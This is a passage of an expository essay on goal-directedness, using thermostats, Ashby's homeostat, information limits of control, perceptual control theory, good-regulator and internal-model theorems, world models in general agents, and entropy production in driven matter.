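The same equation describes a room with no thermostat and one wall touching a very large tank of water at 20 °C, where *K* is the rate at which heat passes through that wall. In the same weather, both rooms settle at the same temperature, whether 18 °C or 17 °C, and they recover from an open window at the same speed. So no record of their temperatures, however long, would show which room has the thermostat.

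Integral action does not distinguish the two rooms. The same equations describe a capacitor that leaks charge to one voltage and is connected to a battery at another through a resistor and a coil in parallel. The current in the coil builds up for as long as there is a voltage difference, just as *w* does. So any definition based only on the equation of motion, including a definition by attractors, has to put a controlled system in the same class as a passive system with the same equation. Interfering with the parts does distinguish the two rooms, as it distinguished the thermostat from the wax.

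| Intervention | Room with a thermostat | Room beside the tank |
|---|---|---|
| The weather turns from 0 to −10 °C | Falls from 18 to 17 °C | Falls from 18 to 17 °C |
| The same, with the sensor's reading stuck at 18 °C | Falls from 18 to 8 °C | Has no sensor |
| Someone cuts the heater's power at 0 °C outside | Falls from 18 to 0 °C | Has no power supply |

Insulating the wall beside the tank would stop both the room's response and the heat. In the thermostat, the two are separate. A temperature sensor that may run on a thousandth of a watt controls 1,800 watts from the mains. Similarly, the nutrient molecules that bind to the bacterium's receptors contribute almost none of the energy for swimming, which comes from protons flowing through the motors that turn its flagella.

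The Principia Cybernetica Web requires a goal-directed system to intervene actively, and separating the signal from the energy it controls makes this requirement usable. An intervention is a flow of energy controlled by a much weaker signal. The ratio between the two is measurable, although no particular ratio marks where control begins. Amplification alone is not enough, since a skier's weight can trigger an avalanche without correcting anything. The signal must also carry information about the system's deviation from its goal, and the energy flow must reduce that deviation.

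### Ashby's second loop

A thermostat with its wires crossed cools a cold room and heats a warm one. In the equation, *K* becomes −9, so every departure from balance grows. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, wanted to explain how an animal could correct this kind of fault by itself. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he started from essential variables, the quantities an animal must keep within limits to survive. Blood glucose, for example, should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. He defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps these variables within their limits. A kitten that walks into a fire has not yet adapted to it, but an experienced cat moves closer as the fire burns down and away as it flares up.

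Ashby's ultrastable system has a second feedback loop that changes the settings of the first. The settings stay fixed while the essential variables are within their limits. When a variable crosses its limit, the settings jump to new values, which may be no better than the old ones, and they keep jumping until the variables stay within their limits.

He built a machine, the homeostat, to demonstrate this. Each of its four units carried a pivoted magnet whose position determined the current the unit sent to the others. Here too, a weak signal on the grid of a vacuum tube governed a current with its own supply. If a magnet swung about 45° from the centre, a relay moved a switch to the next of 25 settings, whose values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The four switches allowed 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. In one run with a single unit, the operator reversed a connection and the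 magnet swung away from the centre, but the first new setting brought it back. After a second reversal, three settings failed before a fourth worked. Ashby pointed out that an ordinary automatic pilot with its ailerons connected the wrong way round would keep increasing the aircraft's roll.

The second loop provides a standard by which the first can be wrong. The faulty thermostat at 25 °C had no such standard, but in an ultrastable system with a limit at 24 °C, the same fault would trigger a change of settings. However, Ashby chose the homeostat's limit himself, whereas an animal's limits depend on what would kill it.

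Random search is also slow. If a hundred two-way switches must all be right at once, and the machine tries one combination a second, the expected wait is 2¹⁰⁰ seconds, or about 4 × 10²² years. If each switch belongs to a separate subsystem that can settle by itself, the whole machine takes only seconds. In a lecture on ultrastability, Di Paolo (2006) describes such "multistable" systems, which consist of ultrastable parts, and adds that nobody has yet specified the mechanisms in real organisms.

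### Requisite variety

Ashby also worked out a limit on what any regulator can achieve. Suppose the outside temperature takes one of eight equally likely values, 0, 2, 4, ..., 14 °C, and the heater has only two settings, 6 and 14 units. With *k* = 1, the room settles at the outside temperature plus the heater's setting. The best policy is to use 14 units when it is 6 °C or colder outside and 6 units otherwise. The room ends up at 14, 16, 18 or 20 °C. No policy can leave fewer than four possible room temperatures, because at least one setting must be used for four or more of the eight outside temperatures, and each of those gives a different room temperature.

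The general form is the law of requisite variety. For a disturbance *D*, a response *R* and an outcome *E*,

*H*(*E*) ≥ *H*(*D*) − *H*(*R*)

Eight equally likely disturbances have an entropy of 3 bits and two responses have at most 1 bit, so the outcome has at least 2 bits, the entropy of four equally likely outcomes. The law assumes that under any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Anyone who knows the response and the outcome can then work out the disturbance, so *H*(*E*|*R*) is at least *H*(*D*|*R*). Learning the response reduces uncertainty about the disturbance by at most *H*(*R*), so *H*(*D*|*R*) is at least *H*(*D*) − *H*(*R*). Learning the response never increases uncertainty about the outcome on average, so *H*(*E*) is at least *H*(*E*|*R*), and therefore at least *H*(*D*) − *H*(*R*).

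The assumption often fails. If melting wax in the walls keeps a room at 20 °C in all eight weathers, the wax merges the disturbances before any regulator acts, and the room then needs no responses. Ashby allowed for partial merging by subtracting a further term. One also has to count responses over the right period. An on-off thermostat has only two settings, but it holds a room near 20 °C because it switches many times a day and each switch adds to the variety of the whole sequence.

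Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called the law of requisite variety a "limited tautology" and argued that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore many phenomena that contradict it. Ashby would have agreed in part, because he held that the law does not depend on experiment. It is a theorem, and an experiment can only show whether a particular regulator meets its assumptions. The Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* goes beyond the theorem by claiming that a controller must have enough internal variety to represent what it controls. The derivation uses only the variety of the controller's responses, and a controller with varied responses, such as a two-position switch, need not represent anything.

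### What a measurement can buy

A regulator with enough responses still needs information to choose between them. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), derived a limit on how much that information can contribute. They described the system's initial state *X* by a probability distribution and asked how far a controller could reduce its entropy. An open-loop controller acts without measuring, like a heater on a timer. In a closed-loop controller, the controller's own state *M* depends on *X*, so that it holds *I*(*X*;*M*) bits of information about the system. If *X*′ is the state after the control action, then

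*H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*′) ≤ Δₒₚₑₙ + *I*(*X*;*M*)

Here Δₒₚₑₙ is the largest entropy reduction that any available action can achieve without measurement, from any starting distribution. Each bit of information gained by measurement therefore allows at most one bit of entropy reduction beyond Δₒₚₑₙ.

The proof in Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* is short. After a particular reading *m*, the controller acts as an open-loop controller would on the narrower range of states that *m* leaves possible. Their entropy is *H*(*X*|*m*), and the action lowers it by at most Δₒₚₑₙ. Averaging over all readings gives

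*H*(*X*′|*M*) ≥ *H*(*X*|*M*) − Δₒₚₑₙ

On average, knowing the reading does not increase an observer's uncertainty about the final state, so *H*(*X*′) ≥ *H*(*X*′|*M*). The bound follows because *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*M*) is *I*(*X*;*M*) by definition.

Their simplest example is a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, with a controller that can only leave it alone or flip it. Without measurement, neither action reduces the uncertainty. A perfect sensor supplies one bit, which lets the controller always set the switch to 0. A sensor that is right three times in four supplies only 0.19 bits, like the bacterium's receptor, and the switch then ends up at 1 a quarter of the time. The entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.81 bits, the largest reduction the bound allows. A controller that could set the switch to 0 from either position would need no sensor.

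Much the same applies to many copies of the heated room, in the same weather but with different starting temperatures. With *C* = 10 and time in hours, leakage alone shrinks the spread of temperatures to about 90% of its initial size in an hour. No heater timetable can shrink it further, because a timetable shifts every room's temperature by the same amount. The proportional loop shrinks the spread to about 37%. This extra reduction is about 1.3 bits, and the sensor has to supply at least that much information during the hour. *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) shows that, over repeated measurements, only new information counts towards the total. In the room beside the tank, the wall also shrinks the spread to 37%, but without any measurement.

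Most of the time a thermostat holds a steady state against small disturbances, and the entropy does not fall. For this case, Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, proved that information must reach the control action at least as fast as the entropy would begin to rise if someone switched the control off. If random gusts disturb the heated room, the bound is *K*/*C* = 0.9 nats an hour, which is again about 1.3 bits. Applying the bound requires first deciding what the room would do without control. If the water tank counts as part of the room's own dynamics, the required rate is zero.

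Unstable systems need measurement just to stay where they are. Touchette and Lloyd simulated the logistic map, a chaotic system in which small differences in the starting point grow rapidly. A feedback rule held it near an unstable point for a hundred steps, and the erratic motion returned as soon as they switched the rule off.

Entropy measures how widely the states are spread, not where they lie. A room that stays within a tenth of a degree of 35 °C scores as well as one that stays equally close to 20 °C. Touchette and Lloyd therefore describe limiting entropy as only a prerequisite of control. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis to more general cost functions. These can favour one temperature over another, but someone has to choose the cost function.

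### Perceptual control theory

William T. Powers, an American medical physicist who turned to psychology, began applying control theory to organisms in the 1950s. His perceptual control theory holds that an animal varies its actions as needed to keep its perceptions at their reference values. Powers proposed that an organism's higher control loops, rather than a designer or user, set the reference values of its lower ones.

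Even the thermostat controls its sensor's reading rather than the room's actual temperature. Suppose a lamp beside the sensor makes it read one degree too high. With 0 °C outside, the room then settles at 17.1 °C and the reading at 18.1 °C. Without the lamp, both would settle at 18.0 °C, so the lamp raises the reading by only 0.1 degrees while the room cools by 0.9.

Powers's test for the controlled variable generalises this. An experimenter picks a candidate variable, predicts how far a disturbance would move it if unopposed, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable moves about as far as predicted, the system is not controlling it. If it hardly moves, the experimenter looks for the action that opposes the disturbance and checks that the system senses the variable, for instance by blocking that sense. This last check rules out the room beside the water tank, which would otherwise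 pass the test.

In tracking experiments that Powers reported in 1978, a participant moved a handle to keep a cursor on a target while a computer added a smooth random disturbance to the cursor's position. The handle's movements mirrored the disturbance almost perfectly, although the participant could see only the cursor's position and not the disturbance itself. The cursor's position correlated only weakly with the handle's, so an observer looking for a stimulus that produced each response would have found almost nothing.

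The psychologist Richard Marken built a demonstration that bears on Scheffler's complaint that too many goals fit the same behaviour. A person uses a mouse that moves several shapes on a screen at once, while a separate random disturbance also moves each shape. The person silently chooses one shape to control. An onlooker can't tell which, because the mouse moves them all, but a computer can identify it by finding the shape whose disturbance the mouse movements cancel.

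In these cases, the participant already knew the answer, but in 2013 Shaffer, Marken and colleagues studied a case where nobody did. They asked people to chase toy helicopters that flew unpredictably. The experiment ruled out the theory that pursuers control optical acceleration, the acceleration of the helicopter's image in their view. It did not decide between two other theories, because control of optical velocity best matched where people ran, while a theory based on straight optical paths best matched how the helicopter moved across their view. The test can therefore rule out candidate variables, but variables that change together are hard to separate. It also assumes that the reference value stays steady long enough to measure, an assumption that can fail when people change their minds.

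### The set point and the boundary

In the heated room, *T*∗ is a number that the engineer puts into the equation. Control theory shows how to hold the room at 20 °C but gives no reason to prefer 20 °C to 12 °C. Another loop could set *T*∗, as in Powers's hierarchy, but that loop would need a reference value too. Engineers can also use inverse optimal control to find a cost function for which a given controller would be optimal, though more than one cost function usually fits.

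The boundary between controller and surroundings is also a choice. Swapping *k* with *K* and *T*ₒᵤₜ with *T*∗ leaves the room's equation unchanged. The winter air can then be read as a controller with a set point of 0 °C and a gain of 1, and the heater as the disturbance. An engineer can reject this reading because the air has no sensor or separate power supply, but rarely needs to, because the customer has already specified a warm room. A biologist studying a bacterium has no such specification and must work out from experiments which part is the controller and what it controls.

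## Must a goal-seeking system contain a model of its surroundings?

Under integral action, the term *w* comes to match the weather, although the controller never measures it. Anyone who knows how fast the room leaks heat can work out the outside temperature from *w*. Several theorems suggest more generally that a system that regulates well must contain a model of what it regulates or of its surroundings. The theorems define "model" in very different ways. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the term as ambiguous in AI research too, where one can view even a policy as containing a model.

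### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, considered a system whose condition *S* varies, a regulator that makes a response *R*, and an outcome *Z* that depends on both. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, for example, *S* includes the bird's flight, *R* is what happens in the hunter's brain, and *Z* is where the shot goes. They called regulation successful if the entropy *H*(*Z*) is as low as possible. They proved that the simplest regulator to achieve this minimum makes exactly one response to each condition of the system, so that *R* = *h*(*S*) for some function *h*, and by "model" they meant only this function.

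Suppose the temperature outside the heated room with *k* = 1 is 0 °C or 8 °C, equally often, and the heater can give out 12 or 20 units. The best regulator uses 20 units when it is 0 °C outside and 12 when it is 8 °C, which keeps the room at 20 °C and makes the entropy zero.

The proof uses the fact that entropy falls when the probabilities of two outcomes become less equal. Two outcomes with probabilities of 0.5 each have an entropy of 1 bit, while probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.97 bits. If a regulator sometimes brings about one outcome and sometimes another in the same condition of the system, it could lower the entropy by favouring whichever outcome is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore always produces the same outcome in a given condition. It may still vary its response if several responses lead to that outcome. For example, a heater with two identical elements could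 switch on either one at random, and the room would be at 20 °C either way.

Conant and Ashby removed such variation by picking one of the equivalent responses. They acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models and called these "unnecessarily complex", but their title omits this qualification. The function *h* may also carry no information. If wax in the walls keeps the room at 20 °C in any weather as long as the heater is off, *h* assigns "off" to every weather, so by this definition an unplugged heater counts as a model of the weather.

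They nevertheless concluded that the brain, as far as it is a successful and efficient regulator, must form models of its environment as it learns. This does not follow if "model" means only that the same condition always gets the same response. They were also thinking mainly of regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance, as a cow does in an icy wind when its skin senses the cold and it produces more heat before its blood cools. They considered regulation by error, as in a thermostat, to be primitive.

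### When a regulator has to store a model

John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) points out that the proof gives the regulator direct access to *S*. A regulator that copied *S* to its output would then count as a model without having inferred anything. Wentworth therefore gives the regulator only data *X* that bear on *S*, and requires it to maximise expected utility, the average utility weighted by probability. If two sets of data imply the same probabilities for *S*, the same response is best for both. So the simplest optimal regulator behaves as if it first calculated those probabilities and then discarded the data. It need not actually do so, because a table listing a response for each set of data would behave the same way.

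Wentworth then found conditions under which the regulator has to store the probabilities. For example, suppose a greenhouse controller observes the evening sky but learns the price of electricity only at midnight, when it has to decide whether to heat. A frost would destroy the crop, and heating until morning costs a fraction *c* of the crop's value, so heating is worthwhile if the probability of frost is greater than *c*. If the controller stored the same thing for skies that imply a 60% and a 70% chance of frost, it would decide wrongly for one of them when *c* = 0.65. So if *c* can take any value, the controller has to store the probability itself. If *c* is always 0.5, it needs only one bit, which records whether frost is more likely than not.

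In general, what the regulator stores corresponds one-to-one to the probability distribution over the system's states if:

- its decisions are optimal;
- some information arrives early and has to be kept until later;
- it stores as little as it can without making worse decisions;
- later information can set so many different problems that any difference in the probabilities changes the best decision in at least one of them.

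Without the condition on storage, the greenhouse controller could keep a photograph of the sky. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends an earlier step of Wentworth's argument to outcomes that are partly random. None of this helps much with a thermostat, because it faces the same problem every day and has almost nothing to remember.

### The internal model principle

In 1976 Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham proved a theorem in control theory that applies to some thermostats. They assumed that the system is linear, so that doubling every input doubles every output, and that the disturbance follows a known linear equation and does not die away. If a controller responds to the error and brings it to zero, and still does so when quantities such as the room's rate of heat loss change slightly, then it must contain a copy of the equation that generates the disturbance.

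A constant outside temperature obeys d*T*ₒᵤₜ/d*t* = 0. Under integral action, d*w*/d*t* = 0 once the error is zero, so the controller contains the same equation that describes the outside temperature. It needs this equation because the heater must keep replacing lost heat even when the error is zero, and the controller must then set the heater's output from its own state.

An engineer could instead add a fixed 20 units to the proportional controller, so that *u* = 9(20 − *T*) + 20. At 0 °C outside, the room then stays at exactly 20 °C. But if the insulation deteriorates and *k* rises from 1 to 1.1, the room settles at 19.8 °C. With integral action, *w* rises to 22 units and the room returns to 20 °C. This is why the theorem requires the controller to tolerate small changes.

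For other disturbances, the controller must contain a copy of different dynamics. A steadily falling temperature has a second derivative of zero, and a controller needs two integrators in series to cancel its effect, so a single integrator left the room half a degree too cold. To cancel a daily temperature cycle, the controller needs an oscillator with a period of 24 hours.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) mention in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* that biologists have applied the principle to organisms as small as bacteria. When the concentration of an attractant rises and stays high, *E. coli* tumbles less often at first, then returns to its usual rate. Enzymes gradually add methyl groups to its receptors until the rate is back to normal, so the level of methylation corresponds to *w*.

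Baltieri and colleagues also examined a more abstract version by Hepburn and Wonham, which does not require linear equations. It makes four assumptions:

1. The environment follows its own course, unaffected by the controller or by the thing it controls.
2. From any starting point, the whole system eventually enters the target set and stays there.
3. Inside the target set, the controller runs by itself and no longer responds to the thing it controls.
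4. For each state of the environment, there is then exactly one possible state of the whole system.

Each environment state therefore corresponds to one controller state, and the correspondence still holds as both change. In the heated room, an outside temperature of *T*ₒᵤₜ corresponds to *w* = 20 − *T*ₒᵤₜ.

Baltieri and colleagues find the fourth assumption hard to motivate. Without it, they prove only that the controller models the whole system, including the controller itself. The third assumption also excludes many useful regulators. For example, a thermostat that must keep a room between 19 °C and 21 °C despite random gusts has to keep responding to the room even while the temperature is within that range.

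### Beliefs attributed to a regulator

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) dropped these assumptions and redefined "model". They asked whether an observer can consistently interpret a regulator's states as beliefs about its environment, even if the regulator does not resemble that environment.

The setup has an agent and an environment that affect each other in discrete, deterministic steps. The agent's state *x* determines its action *a* = *r*(*x*). The environment, in state *y*, responds to the action by moving to a new state *y*′ and producing a sensor reading *s*. The reading then moves the agent to a new state, *u*(*x*, *s*).

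The target set *G* contains the pairs (*x*, *y*) that count as success. It may restrict only the environment, as with a room's temperature, or only the agent, as with an animal's body temperature. The agent is a good regulator if *G* has a non-empty subset *R* that is forward-closed, meaning that a pair in *R* always leads to another pair in *R*. A system that starts in *R* therefore stays in *G* forever.

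A simple example is a thermostat with two states in a room with three possible temperatures: 19, 20 and 21 °C. When the heater is on, the room warms one degree at a time, up to 21 °C. When it is off, the room cools one degree at a time, down to 19 °C. The sensor reads "low" at 19 °C and "high" otherwise. A low reading turns the heater on, and a high reading turns it off.

| Heater now | Room now | Room next | Reading | Heater next |
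|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19 °C | 20 °C | High | Off |
| On | 20 °C | 21 °C | High | Off |
| On | 21 °C | 21 °C | High | Off |
| Off | 19 °C | 19 °C | Low | On |
| Off | 20 °C | 19 °C | Low | On |
| Off | 21 °C | 20 °C | High | Off |

Let the target be 19 °C or 20 °C. The pair (on, 20 °C) is in *G*, but it leads to 21 °C, so it cannot be in *R*. The other three pairs in *G*, (on, 19 °C), (off, 19 °C) and (off, 20 °C), lead only to one another, so they make up the largest possible *R*.

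The belief map *ψ* assigns to each agent state *x* all the environment states *y* for which (*x*, *y*) is in *R*. When the heater is on, the observer attributes to the thermostat the belief that the room is at 19 °C. When the heater is off, the attributed belief is "19 °C or 20 °C". A second map, *φ*, assigns to each *x* an attributed norm, the set of all *y* for which (*x*, *y*) is in *G*. The thermostat's norm is "19 °C or 20 °C" whether the heater is on or off.

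Beliefs also have to change in a reasonable way. The belief attributed to the agent's next state must include every state the room could now be in, given the previous belief, the action and the reading that followed. It may include other states as well, which amounts to forgetting. For example, when the heater is on, the belief is "19 °C". Heating then takes the room to 20 °C, the reading is high and the heater goes off. The new belief, "19 °C or 20 °C", includes the right answer but is vaguer than it could be. From either temperature, the room then goes to 19 °C, the reading is low, the heater comes on, and the belief is again "19 °C".

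The theorem states that an agent is a good regulator exactly when its attributed beliefs are consistent in this way, satisfy the norm, and are not empty in every state. The proof translates the conditions on *R* one at a time:

- Take any pair (*x*, *y*) in *R*, so that *y* is one of the states in *ψ*(*x*), and suppose it leads to (*x*′, *y*′). *R* is forward-closed if (*x*′, *y*′) is always in *R* too, which means that *y*′ is always in *ψ*(*x*′). This is the requirement that beliefs update consistently.
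- *R* has at least one member if *ψ*(*x*) has at least one member for some *x*.
- *R* lies inside *G* if *ψ*(*x*) lies inside *φ*(*x*) for every *x*.

Each step also works in reverse, so the two sides of the theorem describe the same set in two ways. This is why Virgo and colleagues need no assumptions beyond their definition of regulation. It also means that the attributed beliefs give no evidence about the agent's structure beyond the fact that it regulates.

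This definition of regulation is easy to satisfy. Suppose someone crosses the thermostat's wires, so that a low reading turns the heater off and a high one turns it on. If the heater is off and the room is at 19 °C, both stay that way forever, so the thermostat still counts as a good regulator. But from four of the six starting points, the heater ends up permanently on and the room stays at 21 °C. The theorem therefore covers systems that have no useful degree of persistence or plasticity.

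### The doorstop

A doorstop has one state, no sensor and only one possible action. Its target set consists of the conditions in which the door is open. Let *R* be the set of conditions from which the door will stay open, given everything else that will happen in the building. The doorstop is then a good regulator, so under the theorem it counts as having a model, which may include the habits of everyone who uses the door. But the only belief ever attributed to it is that the door is in one of the conditions in *R*.

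Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial interpretation and see no need to take it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, who questions witnesses and rules out suspects until one is left. The detective's beliefs and next steps change with the evidence. Most regulators are somewhere in between. In one of the simple vehicles imagined by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, each of two light sensors drives the wheel on the opposite side, so the vehicle turns towards a lamp. An observer can say the vehicle believes the lamp is on the left, but this belief lasts only as long as the sensor reading.

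The claim that every regulator has a model is therefore true in this sense only because the doorstop counts as having one. Conant and Ashby concluded that anyone designing a regulator must build a model, but Virgo and colleagues reject that conclusion. A more useful question is how far a regulator's success depends on its state varying with its surroundings. Virgo and colleagues leave open how to measure this dependence. Mutual information is an obvious candidate. When the thermostat alternates between (on, 19 °C) and (off, 20 °C), its state provides one bit of information about the room, while the doorstop's provides none. However, a wall thermometer that regulates nothing could provide more information than the thermostat.

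### Probabilities and decisions

The belief map simplifies the interpretation map, which Virgo and colleagues introduced in 2021. An interpretation map assigns each state of a system a probability distribution over something hidden from the system. When an input changes the system's state, the distribution must change as Bayes' theorem requires.

A hypothetical swimmer has food somewhere to its left or right and a receptor that indicates the correct side three times in four. A counter inside it starts at zero, goes up by one after each "right" reading and goes down by one after each "left". An observer can interpret a count of *n* as the belief that the food is on the right with probability 3ⁿ/(1 + 3ⁿ), which is 1/2 at zero, 3/4 after one "right" reading and 9/10 after two. Bayes' theorem gives these values for this receptor. But the counter is equally consistent with a probability of 9ⁿ/(1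 + 9ⁿ), which would be correct if the receptor indicated the correct side nine times in ten. The observer therefore has to examine the receptor to find out which beliefs are accurate.

Biehl and Virgo (2023) added goals to this account by using partially observed decision problems. In such a problem, a solver tries to collect as much reward as possible. Its actions can affect a hidden state that changes over time, and it sees only signals of that state. On their definition, a system can be interpreted as solving the problem if its states can be read as beliefs that follow Bayes' theorem and each of its actions is optimal given those beliefs. If the swimmer moves right when *n* is positive and left when it is negative, it solves a problem that rewards each step towards the food. This definition also has trivial cases. If every outcome brings the same reward, every action is optimal, and any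 system with a consistent interpretation solves the problem.

Baltieri and colleagues showed that when a controller's states correspond to states of the environment, as in the internal model principle, an observer can interpret each controller state as the belief that the environment is in one of the corresponding states. These beliefs are consistent but limited. They never overlap, and new observations do not affect them, because the controller no longer responds to the thing it controls once it is inside the target set. The beliefs "19 °C" and "19 °C or 20 °C" in the thermostat example overlap, so they could not have come from such a correspondence.

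### Agents that pursue many goals

A model in a stronger sense would allow someone to predict what the surroundings would do in response to actions the system is not taking. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that the policy of a sufficiently versatile agent contains one. They define a world model as an approximation of the probabilities *P*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. (They object that Conant and Ashby's theorem shows only that a policy is deterministic, which is poor evidence of a model.)

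Richens and colleagues consider an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. Every state can be reached from every other, and the probabilities of moving between states under each action never change. The agent receives goals as instructions. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain place and then pressing a button there, or a choice between several sequences. The goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the highest possible. Richens and colleagues make no assumption about how the agent works inside.

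One can recover the model by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot's button opens a door with probability 0.3, and the robot must move left or right and then press the button ten times. If it moves left, it succeeds if the door opens at most *r* times. If it moves right, it succeeds if the door opens more than *r* times. With *r* = 2, moving left would succeed with probability 0.38 and moving right with probability 0.62, so an optimal robot moves right. With *r* = 3, moving left would succeed with probability 0.65, so it moves left. The switch between 2 and 3 shows that the probability of the door opening is between about 0.26 and 0.35, and more presses would narrow the range. The robot has to choose before pressing the button, so it cannot learn the probability from the presses.

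The error of the recovered probability satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

For *P* = 0.3, a depth of 101 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. For a rare event with *P* = 0.001, the bound is about 0.005, nearly five times *P*, so the agent's model of such events may be very inaccurate. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error was low and shrank as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

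*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that *δ* is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin for its first move would achieve at least half the best possible probability and reveal nothing. The paper also extends the theorem to environments that the agent cannot fully observe, even though the agent might be unable to tell any two states apart. Cifuentes explains that only the first move in his proof depends on knowing the probability. After that, the agent can wander at random, because there is no time limit and it will eventually make the required attempts by chance. If the goals concerned what the agent observes rather than the true state, it might not need to know the underlying world.

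The theorem establishes that a model can be extracted from the agent's policy, but Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent uses it to plan. They also proved that an agent needs no world model for goals it must achieve with its first action. Even if an agent is optimal for all such goals, it may be impossible to recover the probabilities from its policy.

A thermostat is limited in a different way, because it performs only one task. Its goal lasts indefinitely, but it never has to choose between goals whose difficulty depends on how the room works. The same rule of integral action holds a draughty room and a well-insulated one at 20 °C, so nobody could work out the rate of heat loss from the rule. The controller's current state carries some information about the room, but not enough to predict how the room would respond to other actions. For example, *w* settles at 40 units both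 in a draughty room with *k* = 2 when it is 0 °C outside and in a room with *k* = 1 when it is −20 °C outside.

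## Does thermodynamics drive matter towards purposeful behaviour?

Engineers built the thermostats discussed so far, and natural selection shaped the bacteria. Some physicists have asked whether energy flowing through ordinary matter could produce similar behaviour without engineers or natural selection. Their work bears on three separate claims: that matter driven by a flow of energy forms ordered patterns, that it becomes adapted to whatever drives it, and that it acquires goals. The evidence for ordered patterns is very strong, but that evidence gives little support to the claim about goals.

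### Order in driven matter

If someone gently heats a shallow pan of oil from below, heat passes through the still oil by conduction. Above a certain temperature difference, the oil begins to circulate in a regular pattern of cells, because warm oil expands and rises too fast for friction and conduction to stop it. Like a hurricane, these convection cells are dissipative structures, and they disappear when the heating stops. They are consistent with the second law of thermodynamics, because the heat flowing from hot to cold produces more than enough entropy to make up for their order.

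The ecological psychologist Rod Swenson has proposed a "law of maximum entropy production", which he applies to fluids, organisms and minds alike. Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, describe it as a rule for choosing between paths. Of the paths open to a system, it takes the one that increases entropy fastest under the given constraints. Convection cells seem to be a good example. A heat flow *Q* from a temperature *T*ₕ to a lower temperature *T*꜀ produces entropy at the rate

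*σ* = *Q*(1/*T*꜀ − 1/*T*ₕ)

With the bottom of the pan at 310 kelvin and the top at 300, a heat flow of 100 watts produces entropy at about 0.011 watts per kelvin. If convection doubles the heat flow at the same temperatures, entropy production also doubles.

However, this holds only if the two temperatures are fixed. Suppose the heater always supplies 100 watts. Once the oil circulates, it can carry those 100 watts with half the temperature difference, so the bottom of the pan cools to 305 kelvin and entropy production falls by half. The cells form in both cases because warm oil rises. Froese and colleagues also cite mixed results from simulations. In some systems with several possible steady states, the one with the highest entropy production is favoured, but there are counterexamples, including a 2016 study of convection by Bartlett and Virgo. It is also unclear over what region and period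 a system is supposed to maximise its entropy production.

Ray and Boyd (2025), in *Large Dense Thermodynamic Networks Nearly Minimize Entropy Production*, tested the idea on a very broad class of systems. Each system has a finite number of states and jumps between them at random, at fixed rates. If *p*(*s*) is the probability of state *s* and *R*(*s*→*s*′) is the rate of jumps from *s* to *s*′, the entropy production is

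*σ* = Σ *p*(*s*)*R*(*s*→*s*′) ln[*p*(*s*)*R*(*s*→*s*′) / *p*(*s*′)*R*(*s*′→*s*)]

where the sum runs over all pairs of states in both directions.

A ring of three states, A, B and C, shows why a steady state never reaches the maximum rate of entropy production. Let the system jump forwards round the ring at a rate of two per second and backwards at one per second. In the steady state, each state has a probability of one third, and entropy production is 0.69 nats per second. If the system is in A with 99% probability and the rest is split equally between B and C, the rate is about 16 nats per second. At 99.99% it is about 30. The rate grows without limit as the probabilities of B and C approach zero, because there is a large net flow of probability into these nearly empty states. In a steady state the probabilities do not change, so there is no net flow into any state.

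Ray and Boyd found that the steady state does not generally reach the minimum either. It reaches it only if every state contributes equally to the entropy production, as in the ring above. In their own three-state example, this happened at equilibrium and at one other setting of the external drive. They also generated large random networks. In networks of 729 states, all connected to each other, the steady state produced only about 5% more entropy than the minimum, while randomly chosen probabilities produced roughly twice the minimum. In networks where each state had about four connections, the gap between the steady state and the minimum grew by orders of magnitude as the network became larger.

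Slowing down every jump into and out of a single state also creates a large gap. The system would produce the least entropy by staying in the slow state, but in its steady state it still spends time in all the others. Most substances in a living cell take part in only a few reactions, so the cell's chemistry probably resembles the sparse networks more than the dense ones.

These results rule out a maximum over all possible probabilities, but they do not settle whether a system with several steady states tends to end up in the one that produces the most entropy. Ray and Boyd cite studies that reach opposite conclusions on this, and acknowledge that their own results depend on how they generated the networks.

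### The heat of self-replication

The physicist Jeremy England approached adaptation by way of self-replication. In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012), he derived a minimum for the heat that a replicator must release. The argument starts from the fact that any molecular process can in principle run backwards. The more heat a process releases, the less likely its exact reversal is. Suppose each replicator makes copies at a rate *g* and reverts to its ingredients at a rate *δ*. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) gives the resulting growth as

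*n*(*t*) = *n*(0)e^((*g* − *δ*)*t*)

England's bound is then

*βq* + Δ*s* ≥ ln(*g*/*δ*)

Here *q* is the heat released per copy, and Δ*s* is the change in the replicator's internal entropy in units of Boltzmann's constant, *k*. The factor *β* is 1/(*kT*), where *T* is the temperature, so *βq* is the heat in units of *kT*, which is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

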